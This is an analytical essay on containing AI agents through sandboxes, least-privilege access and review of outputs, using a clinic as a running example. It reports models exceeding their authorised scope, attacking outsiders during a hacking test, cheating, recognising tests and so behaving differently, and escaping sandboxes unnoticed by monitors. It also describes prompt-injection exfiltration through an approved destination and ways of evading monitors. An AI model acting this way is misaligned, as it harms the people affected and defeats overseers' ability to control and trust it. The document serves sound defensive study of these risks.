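In May 2026, Anthropic described a leak through an approved destination in Claude Cowork. The product runs code in a virtual machine that can reach one folder of the user's choice. Its allowlist has to include Anthropic's own service, because Claude can't work without it. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the folder could make Claude send the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The checkpoint let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic's engineers wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly", even though the data got out.

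The engineers now think of each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that destination, whereas before they had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe places to send data. Anthropic's service, for example, answers questions but also stores files for anyone with an account. If the clinic approved a website so its agent could look up drug names, it would also be approving any upload form or message board on that site.

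Anthropic also found that the hypervisors, gVisor and the standard system-call filter in its sandboxes had all been dependable, while the checkpoint it had built itself had failed. Its engineers attribute this to skilled attackers having tested the established tools for far longer, and they advise other developers to be wary of custom components. This is one company's experience with three products, and established tools have flaws too, as the 2024 container case shows. Developers also can't avoid custom parts entirely. A hypervisor has no information about which Anthropic account belongs to the user, so developers had to write a check for that.

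Defenders of sandboxing can fairly reply that people found these faults and fixed them, which is how widely used security tools improve. After the report, Anthropic added a checkpoint inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests made with the session's own credential, which blocks uploads to an attacker's account. The isolation had also limited the damage, since Claude could reach only the one folder.

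The reply is a good reason to keep using sandboxes, but it doesn't successfully defend P2. The repair covers one service, and the owner of a sandbox with twenty approved destinations would need to know what a program can do at each of them. There may also be faults that nobody has found yet. Anthropic warns that once hidden instructions have led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. This is Lampson's point about leaks, and it means a clean record is weak evidence that nothing has leaked.

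Isolation can also make leaks harder to detect by blocking security software. Many companies install software on employees' computers that watches for signs of an attack. Corporate customers asked Anthropic why theirs could not inspect what Claude Cowork was doing. It could not because the barrier that confined Claude also blocked the software. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve records of events afterwards, but it acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. A clinic that put its agent in a virtual machine would need separate monitoring, either inside the machine or at the points where data leaves it.

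### How many people use a sandbox

A sandbox protects only the people who use one, and many users of coding agents apparently don't use one. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) currently ran their agents in an isolated environment, 7 (10.3%) had stopped doing so, and 35 (51.5%) had never done so. Only two of the 26 had a separate machine for this.

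Of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, 11 didn't know of a good option and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Six of the seven who had stopped using one also thought it wasn't worth the effort. Current and former users complained most about setting up their tools again from scratch, getting network connections to work and sharing files with the sandbox. The last two problems come partly from isolation itself, since a barrier that stops an agent from reaching the user's files also makes it harder for the user to share files with the agent. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

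The survey was small and informal. Prasakis recruited people through his professional network, a startup community in Zurich and a course at Georgia Tech, and says the results don't generalise. He ran the survey to inform the design of his own sandbox. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so he expects the true rate of sandbox use to be well below 38%. But seven of the people who said they had never used a sandbox also said that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient, so some of them may have been using one already.

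## Least-privilege access: limiting what a failure can damage

A copy of the data may still contain a working password, and a sandbox may leak through an opening its owner approved. P3, the claim that minimal access limits the damage from any failure, is meant to cover both cases. The claim is sound as long as the access limit holds, but owners often don't know what access a task requires, and permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

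### The rule and how it applies to agents

Saltzer and Schroeder stated the rule of least privilege in 1975: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. The rule also makes faults easier to trace. If only two programs can edit allergy records, the clinic has only two to examine when a record disappears.

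They also recommended that a program should have no access until someone grants it. If the clinic forgets to grant something, the agent gets stuck and the staff notice. If the clinic instead lists what the agent may not do, a forgotten entry leaves a gap that the staff might not notice until something goes wrong.

The simplest way to limit an agent is to restrict its ability to change files. Claude Cowork lets users share a folder in one of three modes: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. The clinic's agent could search for duplicates in read-only mode and then prepare merged records in no-delete mode, although it could still overwrite a good file with a bad one. Anthropic says companies can use an agent far more widely if it can only read a database than if it can change live data.

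Credentials can also be limited. A scoped token allows only certain actions, and an expiring token stops working after a set time. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and the agent gets a single-session token with fewer rights than the user has. Cancelling that token doesn't affect the user's access. The PocketOS token, by contrast, allowed far more than its purpose required.

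An agent also needs an identity. If the clinic's agent logs in as one of the doctors, it has all of that doctor's rights, and the records show its edits as the doctor's. A separate account lets the clinic give the agent fewer rights and tell who changed what. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, recommend distinct identities for agents that act for a team. Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have its own identity across products or act as an extension of its user, and suggests the answer may be a mixture of both.

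The owner can require a second party's consent for irreversible actions. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this to a safe-deposit box, which takes two keys to open. Díaz and colleagues want a person to confirm large deletions, significant payments and changes to security settings.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, apply least privilege to data as well as actions. In their design, a long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with outside services. For each task it starts a short-lived agent, which receives only the data the task needs and disappears afterwards. In their example, a traveller is planning a trip to Paris, and the agent receives a flight-search result containing a hidden instruction to pay an attacker $500. An agent that had only the travel dates and destination would have no card details with which to pay.

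Most real systems fall far short of this standard. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and another finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed. Agents can make the problem worse by their choice of tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that, on a test called ToolPrivBench, models often pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, especially after a temporary failure.

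### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Much of an agent's excess access is ambient authority, meaning rights a program has because of where it runs, whether or not its task needs them. An agent running on an administrator's computer may be able to use every password saved there.

In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) tested a small agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with and without protections. When its environment contained secrets and had no protections, the agent accessed them in all ten runs. In another scenario, it used a general command-running tool in four of ten runs, although simple file tools would have been enough. Light protections, such as removing the secrets from the environment, greatly reduced unsafe behaviour. These rates are weak evidence about agents in general, because Goel ran each scenario only ten times and designed the scenarios to illustrate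 these risks.

Ambient authority is especially dangerous when a program works for other people. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. One of its compilers, a program that translated users' code into a form the computer could run, had permission to write files in its own folder because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same folder. Users could choose where the compiler saved a debugging report, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in that folder.

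A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone induces to use its own permissions on their behalf. Hardy's compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. Adding checks did not solve this, because each new permission made some secure program insecure and each new restriction broke a legitimate one. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

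He preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that identify an object and prove the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the report file along with the code. A user with no ticket for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it, even if he knew its name.

Goel describes a modern version in which a company's assistant has company-wide credentials, so an employee can ask it for documents she couldn't open herself. At the clinic, a receptionist might get psychiatric notes this way. The usual remedy is an "on-behalf-of" token, which gives the agent only the rights of the person asking. Goel warns that such tokens take work to manage and can interrupt legitimate tasks if too narrow.

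On-behalf-of tokens don't solve prompt injection. If a doctor asks the agent to summarise the referral letter with the hidden instruction, the agent properly has the doctor's rights, and the attacker who wrote the letter can use them. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agent programs they tested put trusted and untrusted material into the same model context, the text the model processes together. Hardy's compiler needed a way to indicate whose authority it was using. A language model could have one and still choose the wrong authority, because the letter influences the choice. The clinic can still limit what the agent can reach while it reads the letter, ideally to the letter and one patient's record.

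### What a limit is worth

A rough formula shows why a limit on damage can be worth more than a better-behaved agent:

Expected loss = number of failures × reachable damage

Suppose an agent fails ten times a year, and each failure costs $1 million with full access but $5,000 with scoped access. Scoping the agent's access would then cut the expected annual loss from $10 million to $50,000. In this invented example, the loss falls 200-fold without any improvement in the agent.

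The $50,000 total is correct only if the limit always works. If the limit does not hold in one case in a hundred, the average failure costs 0.99 × $5,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $14,950, and ten failures cost $149,500 on average.

| How often the limit fails | Expected loss from ten failures |
|---|---|
| Never | $50,000 |
| 1 case in 1,000 | $59,950 |
| 1 case in 100 | $149,500 |
| 1 case in 10 | $1,045,000 |
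| Always | $10,000,000 |

If the limit fails in one case in a hundred, those rare breaches account for $100,000 of the $149,500. Eliminating the ordinary $5,000 loss would save less than $50,000, while making the limit ten times as reliable would save almost $90,000. So once a limit is fairly narrow, its owner gains more from testing it than from narrowing it further.

One objection is that people supervise an agent less once they trust its limits, so failures become more frequent. Anthropic presents being able to relax oversight as a benefit of a tight boundary. In this example, though, failures would have to rise from 10 to about 669 a year before the limited agent cost as much as the unlimited one.

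More seriously, the formula treats failures as accidents, but an attacker can keep trying until an attempt gets past the limit. Anthropic reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, but in 5 to 6% of cases when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt between them. Those figures measure the model's own resistance, but an access limit with a gap in it would face the same repeated attempts.

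The agent's mistakes are also not always independent of the limit's failures. At PocketOS, the agent's mistake was to find and use a token that gave it more access than intended. For that kind of failure, the one-in-a-hundred assumption would be far too optimistic.

### Approval fatigue

Many products limit an agent by asking the user before each risky action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally read files freely but asked permission to change a file, run a command or use the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic's engineers blame approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests pay less attention to each. They added a sandbox that let the agent write in its project folder without asking and blocked the network by default. This change cut requests by 84%.

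Users were approving 97% of permission requests by the time Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless, but the publication describes an experiment that provides stronger evidence. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automatic check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

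The testers worked in a test environment and may have cared less than they would about their own code. Anthropic also used the results to justify making the automatic check its default. Still, fatigue would produce this kind of drop within a session.

With the invented losses from the table, a check that catches 13.6% of ten failures costing $1 million each leaves an expected loss of $8.64 million, and one that catches 89% leaves $1.1 million. Both are well above the $149,500 for scoped access with an imperfect limit. Owners can combine a check with a limit, and the check may catch mistakes in setting the limit. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and the automatic check stopped Claude when it tried to grant full administrative control.

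People seem to take more care over larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual requests. The higher rate suggests that they read the plans, though it doesn't show that they reject the right ones. The clinic could therefore let the agent correct phone numbers in the snapshot without asking, but require a doctor's approval before it deletes a patient's record. Review of the finished work is a separate safeguard, which falls under P4.

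Approval gives no protection if an attacker has deceived the approver. That was the situation in Anthropic's staged phishing test of February 2026, in which Claude sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Whether Claude's safeguards block an action depends largely on what the user wants, and here the user had entered the instructions himself. Anthropic's engineers think a human contractor would also have sent the credentials.

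They conclude that only limits in the environment would have worked, either denying the agent access to the folder with the credentials or blocking the transfer with network rules. When staff later discussed the prompt in the company's chat, someone pointed out that some internal agents read that chat. The team added a marker to the discussion to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

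An agent can be dangerous even if it has only the permissions its job requires. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Suppose the clinic's agent reads referral letters, looks up the patients and emails replies. Its job requires all three permissions, but a malicious letter could contain instructions to email someone's records to the attacker. P3 still limits the damage, but the attacker could steal every record the agent can read.

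Willison distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of such attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. He recommends removing one of the three abilities, usually the ability to send data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, released in June 2026, does this by limiting outgoing network requests. Malicious instructions can still distort an answer, but using them to extract data is much harder. Willison approves of the design because it relies on fixed rules rather than another AI model, which an attacker might also deceive.

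When a product can't work without the outward channel, as in Anthropic's approved-destination case, the other option is to make the model itself resist prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models with the automatic check on, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. An Anthropic employee suggested the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

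Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that any check could catch a malicious software package that looked like a routine part of the job. The attacks in the test were tuned to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so attacks tuned to newer models may succeed more often. The result is impressive, but it is too early to rely on it for the clinic's email agent.

The clinic's record-cleaning job is safer because it requires giving the agent private data and untrusted letters but no outward channel. Its safety depends on the seal. If P2 fails, P3 does little to protect confidentiality, because the job gives the agent access to every record.

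Owners could also write rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, but these rules can block legitimate work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested some on 600 tasks at an invented company with six departments. Without the system's main safeguard, the rules removed 11.5 to 13.6% of the permissions available to three departments, weighted by risk, but also blocked 6 to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

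### Tasks with no known minimum

Least privilege depends on knowing in advance what access a job requires. This is easy when the job is correcting phone numbers, but harder when the clinic asks its agent to find out why so many patients miss appointments. The agent might need the calendar, the reminder system or the doctors' notes, depending on what it finds. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed access rules quickly become inadequate when an agent's plan changes as it learns. The agent gets stuck if the clinic grants too little access, but granting everything it might need does little to limit the damage from a failure.

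Google's approach, as Díaz and colleagues present it, is to match an agent's permissions to its current purpose and the user's intent, instead of keeping them at one fixed minimum. For example, a general assistant should lose the ability to delete files while it helps with creative writing. The agent must not be able to extend its own permissions beyond what someone has authorised in advance, and users must be able to inspect and withdraw its permissions. Willison called this more sophisticated than any other approach to agent permissions he had seen. The reasoning is that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another, as *SkillScope* (2026) points out. Reading a patient's notes is necessary for summarising them but not for changing her phone number.

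In Noyan's main experiment, the system first limited each agent to its department's permissions. A small language model then read the task description and predicted which of those permissions the task needed. Compared with giving every agent every permission, department limits alone cut risk-weighted exposure by 27.9%. Adding the task-level limits raised the reduction to 84.4%.

But 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a practical system should keep this below 10%. A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrongly withheld permissions in 11% of tasks, but it granted too much in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. The 84.4% also includes permissions that the system removed by mistake. The test tasks also had known correct answers, which open-ended work doesn't have.

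An attacker who can alter the task description may be able to obtain wider permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises the same concern and adds that the field has no agreed way to evaluate these systems. It recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

The clinic could start the agent with narrow access and let it ask for more, with each extension ending when the job does. That brings back approval requests, but a doctor is more likely to read each one if there are three in an afternoon rather than three hundred.

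### Rights that pass from one program to another

Agents increasingly divide work among sub-agents, and the simplest setup gives each one the main agent's full access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that a sub-agent receive no more authority than its subtask requires.

With that restriction, dividing the work can improve security. A sub-agent with no other access could read the referral letter and return only the patient's name, the date and the drug. But Anthropic warns that the main agent may trust a sub-agent's report more than the letter itself. The main agent would then be more likely to follow any instruction that passed from the letter into the report.

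Ordinary programs can extend an agent's reach in the same way. Goel describes a sandboxed agent that can start a company's software-release process. The agent itself has few rights, but the process runs with credentials for the live system. The clinic would have the same problem if its agent could write to only one folder, but a nightly import program copied that folder's contents into the live database. To work out how much damage a failure could do, the clinic has to include what other programs will do with the agent's output.

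### Who has to enforce the limit

The company that develops an agent can't enforce least privilege alone, because it often doesn't control where the agent runs. It can supply narrow default settings, but whoever installs the agent chooses its account, files and tools. This is especially true of programs like OpenClaw, which users can extend with add-ons written by strangers. Pirch and colleagues found that running such agents securely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration.

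Users also loosen the limits they are given. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the program to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Some of those users may have been running the agent in a sandbox, which would make skipping the checks reasonable.

Least-privilege access also depends on the services an agent connects to, because a customer can't create a token with narrower permissions than the service allows. For the phone-number job, the clinic needs database software that can restrict an account to one column. The clinic then has to use that account, even when the administrator's password would be quicker.

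## What leaves the sandbox: answers, changes and safety verdicts

P4 is the claim that people can check what leaves the sandbox before anyone uses it. How well they can do so depends on the kind of output. The clinic's agent might answer a question, such as how many patients have no allergy on file, or it might produce corrected records for the live database. The clinic might also watch the agent behave well for a month and conclude that the agent no longer needs a sandbox. That conclusion is also an output, and the hardest of the three to check.

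### Answers from a boxed oracle

Long before companies sold agents, philosophers and computer scientists debated whether a machine far more intelligent than people would be safe if it could only answer questions. They called such a machine an oracle and its isolated computer a box. In a 1993 essay, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine a prisoner under house arrest whose masters think a million times more slowly than he does. Vinge argued that over years of his own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

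In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. An oracle affects the world through whoever acts on its answers, and people consult it because they can't work out the answers themselves.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. If an oracle splits a huge number into two factors, anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying them. The clinic's agent could list suspected duplicates with the evidence for each pair, and a receptionist could phone the patients to confirm. But if a doctor asks for the best treatment for a rare disease, she may have no way to check the answer except to try it.

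The clinic could also restrict the form of the answers. An agent that may only reply yes or no to "Are these two records the same person?" has no room to persuade anybody. It can still be wrong, and a wrong yes merges two patients' records. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and one of the three authors, suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only if all of them agree. If two oracles each get 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.25% of the time. Two language models trained on much the same text will probably share many errors, so the real figure would be higher.

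Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, tried to show by role-play that a person guarding the box would not be a reliable barrier. He played the AI, and a volunteer who was confident of resisting played the gatekeeper. They talked by text for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could win by refusing to let the AI out. In the first two games, in 2002, both gatekeepers let him out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger sums of money, winning one and losing two.

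These games refute the claim that nobody determined to keep the box shut would ever open it, but they prove little else. Five games are a tiny sample, the gatekeepers were volunteers, and they knew that giving in would do no harm. Yudkowsky also kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't judge what persuaded the three who gave in. A superintelligent AI might be far more persuasive than he was. On the other hand, an organisation could require two people's consent to open the box and keep both of them from talking to the AI.

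*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, addresses the more practical problem of testing AGI safely, and surveys what a container for such tests would need. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. A careful developer would want to test such a system before using it, but the test might be dangerous, because the system could tamper with its test environment or talk its operators into something harmful. AI companies and governments now run tests of this kind routinely.

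In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided the ways of controlling a very capable AI into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. Boxing is a form of capability control, while most of what researchers now call alignment is motivation selection. Bostrom recommended boxing only as a supplement to alignment. That order makes sense because a box has to withstand every escape attempt by an AI that may be better at finding weaknesses than the box's builders were. Even if the AI never escapes, its owner will want to use it for jobs that a box prevents.

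### What the undecidability proof rules out

Some computer scientists have argued that perfect containment is mathematically impossible. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) bases its proof on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can answer this for every program and every input, so computer scientists call the problem undecidable.

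Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. That strategy needs a checker that can tell harmful runs from harmless ones.

1. Assume that a perfect checker exists. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
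2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if T finishes, since running T in isolation harms nobody.
4. Give the new program to the checker. If the checker reports harm, T finishes on I, and if it reports no harm, T runs forever.
5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for any T and I. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the perfect checker can't exist.

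To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world.

The proof is valid, but it concerns a checker that must judge every possible program, and it leaves open whether people can settle the question for a particular program. The paper's own example of busy beavers has since shown the difference. These are the simple programs of a given size that write the most symbols before they stop, and no general procedure can identify them. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 candidates with five internal states remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called bbchallenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

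The definition of containment is also stricter than a cautious owner needs, because it requires the checker to let every harmless program run. The contradiction disappears if the checker may also answer "not proven safe" and the owner refuses to run any program that gets this answer. The checker could then give that answer for the trick program in step 2, which reveals nothing about whether T finishes. However, the owner will also refuse many harmless programs.

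Alfonseca and colleagues grant that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. But they argue that this doesn't help with a superintelligence, because people would want to use one on problems like epidemics and poverty, which need a general program with the whole world as its input. This is a serious objection to the usefulness of a verified AI, but it belongs to P5 and doesn't show that containing a less general system is impossible.

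Most sandboxes don't depend on predicting harm. A computer with no network card sends nothing over a network cable, whatever program it runs. The clinic can also stop its agent after an hour, so it doesn't need to know whether the agent would run forever. Similar reasoning shows that no tool can determine for every ordinary program whether it would ever delete a file, yet banks confine ordinary programs well enough to use them. The proof does rule out an automatic inspector at the sandbox's exit that never misses a harmful output and never blocks a harmless one.

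### Merging changes into the live system

The clinic can return the agent's corrections without erasing what staff have entered since the snapshot by comparing three versions of each record: the original snapshot, the agent's corrected copy and the live record. If only the agent has changed a phone number, the software proposes the agent's version. If only the staff have changed it, the live record stays as it is. If both have changed it, a person decides.

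If staff change 2% of records a day, as in the earlier figures, an agent that corrects 5,000 records in one day will have corrected about 100 that staff also changed, which is few enough for someone to review. But the comparison won't find every conflict. Suppose the agent merges the two Maria Lopezes in the snapshot, and the next day a receptionist adds a second emergency contact to one of their records, showing that they are different women. The merge is wrong, but the software reports no conflict because the agent and the receptionist changed different fields.

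In any job that changes something, safety therefore depends on review. If a tired doctor approves a harmful change, it enters the live database with the clinic's full authority, however secure the hypervisor is.

If the agent proposes 200 changes a day and 2% of them are harmful, that makes four harmful changes a day, or 1,460 a year. If reviewers catch 90% of those, about 146 a year still reach the live database. The table varies these invented figures. Its first row uses a catch rate of 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that paid testers refused in Anthropic's experiment on approval fatigue.

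| Harmful share of changes | Share that review catches | Harmful changes reaching the live database in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.6% | 1,261 |
| 2% | 90% | 146 |
| 2% | 99% | About 15 |
| 0.2% | 90% | About 15 |

Making the agent ten times as reliable helps exactly as much as making the reviewers miss a tenth as many errors. Both are difficult. At two minutes per change, reviewing 200 changes already takes six hours and forty minutes, most of a working day. If reviewers also wrongly object to 5% of the 196 good changes, they flag about ten good changes and fewer than four bad ones each day. Nearly three-quarters of their objections are then mistaken, and people who learn that most alarms are false tend to stop raising them.

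The clinic can make review easier by sorting the changes. A simple program can check that every new phone number has the right number of digits and that no change removes an allergy, so a doctor can concentrate on merges and deletions. For a big batch of routine corrections, staff could check a random sample. If they check 300 out of 40,000 and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, but that could still mean nearly 400 wrong records. And if the hidden instruction in the referral letter has led the agent to delete one patient's penicillin allergy, the sample has less than a 1% chance of including that patient.

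AI models can also review changes, often better than people who have hundreds of requests to read. Their measured accuracy depends heavily on the faults used to test them. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models. The researchers gave an agent 30 tasks that involved writing code to set up cloud computers. They also gave it a secret harmful side task, such as switching off a security setting, and told it to avoid detection. A monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read everything the agent did, including its written reasoning. It missed 0.2% to 0.5% of successful harmful actions with standard attacks, and up to 23% when the researchers prepared the attacks more carefully.

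Of the clinic's 1,460 harmful changes a year, a reviewer with a 0.2% miss rate would let through about three, and one with a 23% miss rate would let through about 336. The second figure is too high for ordinary mistakes, which nobody has disguised, and OpenAI's monitor was a retired one. Still, the result shows that a reviewer's score on easy faults poorly predicts how it will do against an attacker.

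Monitors may also lose some of the evidence they use now. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that many monitors read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and that recent models need to write less of that reasoning down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the institute's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes.

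In another of the institute's tests, researchers told models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind these figures, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

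Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories have tightened containment quickly but that their ability to detect a loss of control has lagged. The clinic's position is easier than a laboratory's in one respect, because it can check a phone number by reading the proposed change, without having to understand the agent's reasoning.

### Whether good behaviour in a sandbox predicts behaviour outside

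A sandbox can also be used to test whether an AI is safe to release. An AI that behaves safely there may still behave unsafely in the live system because the conditions differ. The snapshot has no impatient receptionist, and nobody edits a record while the agent is working on it. The AI may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

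A sandbox test can be much less informative if a harmful agent recognises it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the clinic thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent would do serious harm on the live database. A safe agent always passes the sandbox test, and a harmful one passes 20% of the time. If the agent passes, the chance that it is harmful falls to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2%. But if a harmful agent usually recognises the test and therefore passes 90% of the time, the chance after a pass is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.90), or about 9%, which is almost the same as before the test.

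Models recognise tests more often than they used to. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude recognised a test of web research and obtained the answers to it, so recognition can distort measures of ability as well as safety. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was reasoning at length.

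The most detailed evidence comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI's October report on a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people outside a hacking test. The researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with an approved target, and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The newer Claude models did so in 1% of runs or fewer, and Opus 5.5 never did.

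The newer Claude models look much safer, but far more of their runs also mentioned that the exercise might be a test of their alignment. This possibility came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. So Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct rather than better recognition of tests.

GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite problem. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. If it treated the exercise as unreal, it may have done things that it would not do on the real internet, which would make the 32% too high. Attacking an outsider broke its instructions even in a simulation.

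OpenAI's own test gave a very different result for the same model. The company built it after another incident, to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The two tests differ in too many ways to show which is closer to Astra's behaviour in real use, but a customer who had seen only one of them would have had the wrong degree of confidence in the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on the model's testing, acknowledges that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

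Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use, where the models met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially. Telling it something false about the test's purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction. A model that misjudges a test's purpose may therefore fail the test but behave properly in real use.

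*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that appears to conflict with this result, though the two may be compatible. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment where cheating was possible. When the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. But the line also said that the benchmark measured "agent behaviour", which reveals a good deal about its purpose and may explain the apparent conflict. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment.

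Asking the model what it would do is no substitute for watching it. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation and edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding increasing evidence that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they asked the model directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope. When they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 such edits. With an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Similarly, the clinic could question its agent at length about patient safety and learn little about how it will handle a difficult merge.

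Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model suspects it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight, since a model that has recognised the test might behave well for that reason alone. Sandbox tests therefore provide better evidence that an agent is unsafe than that it is safe.

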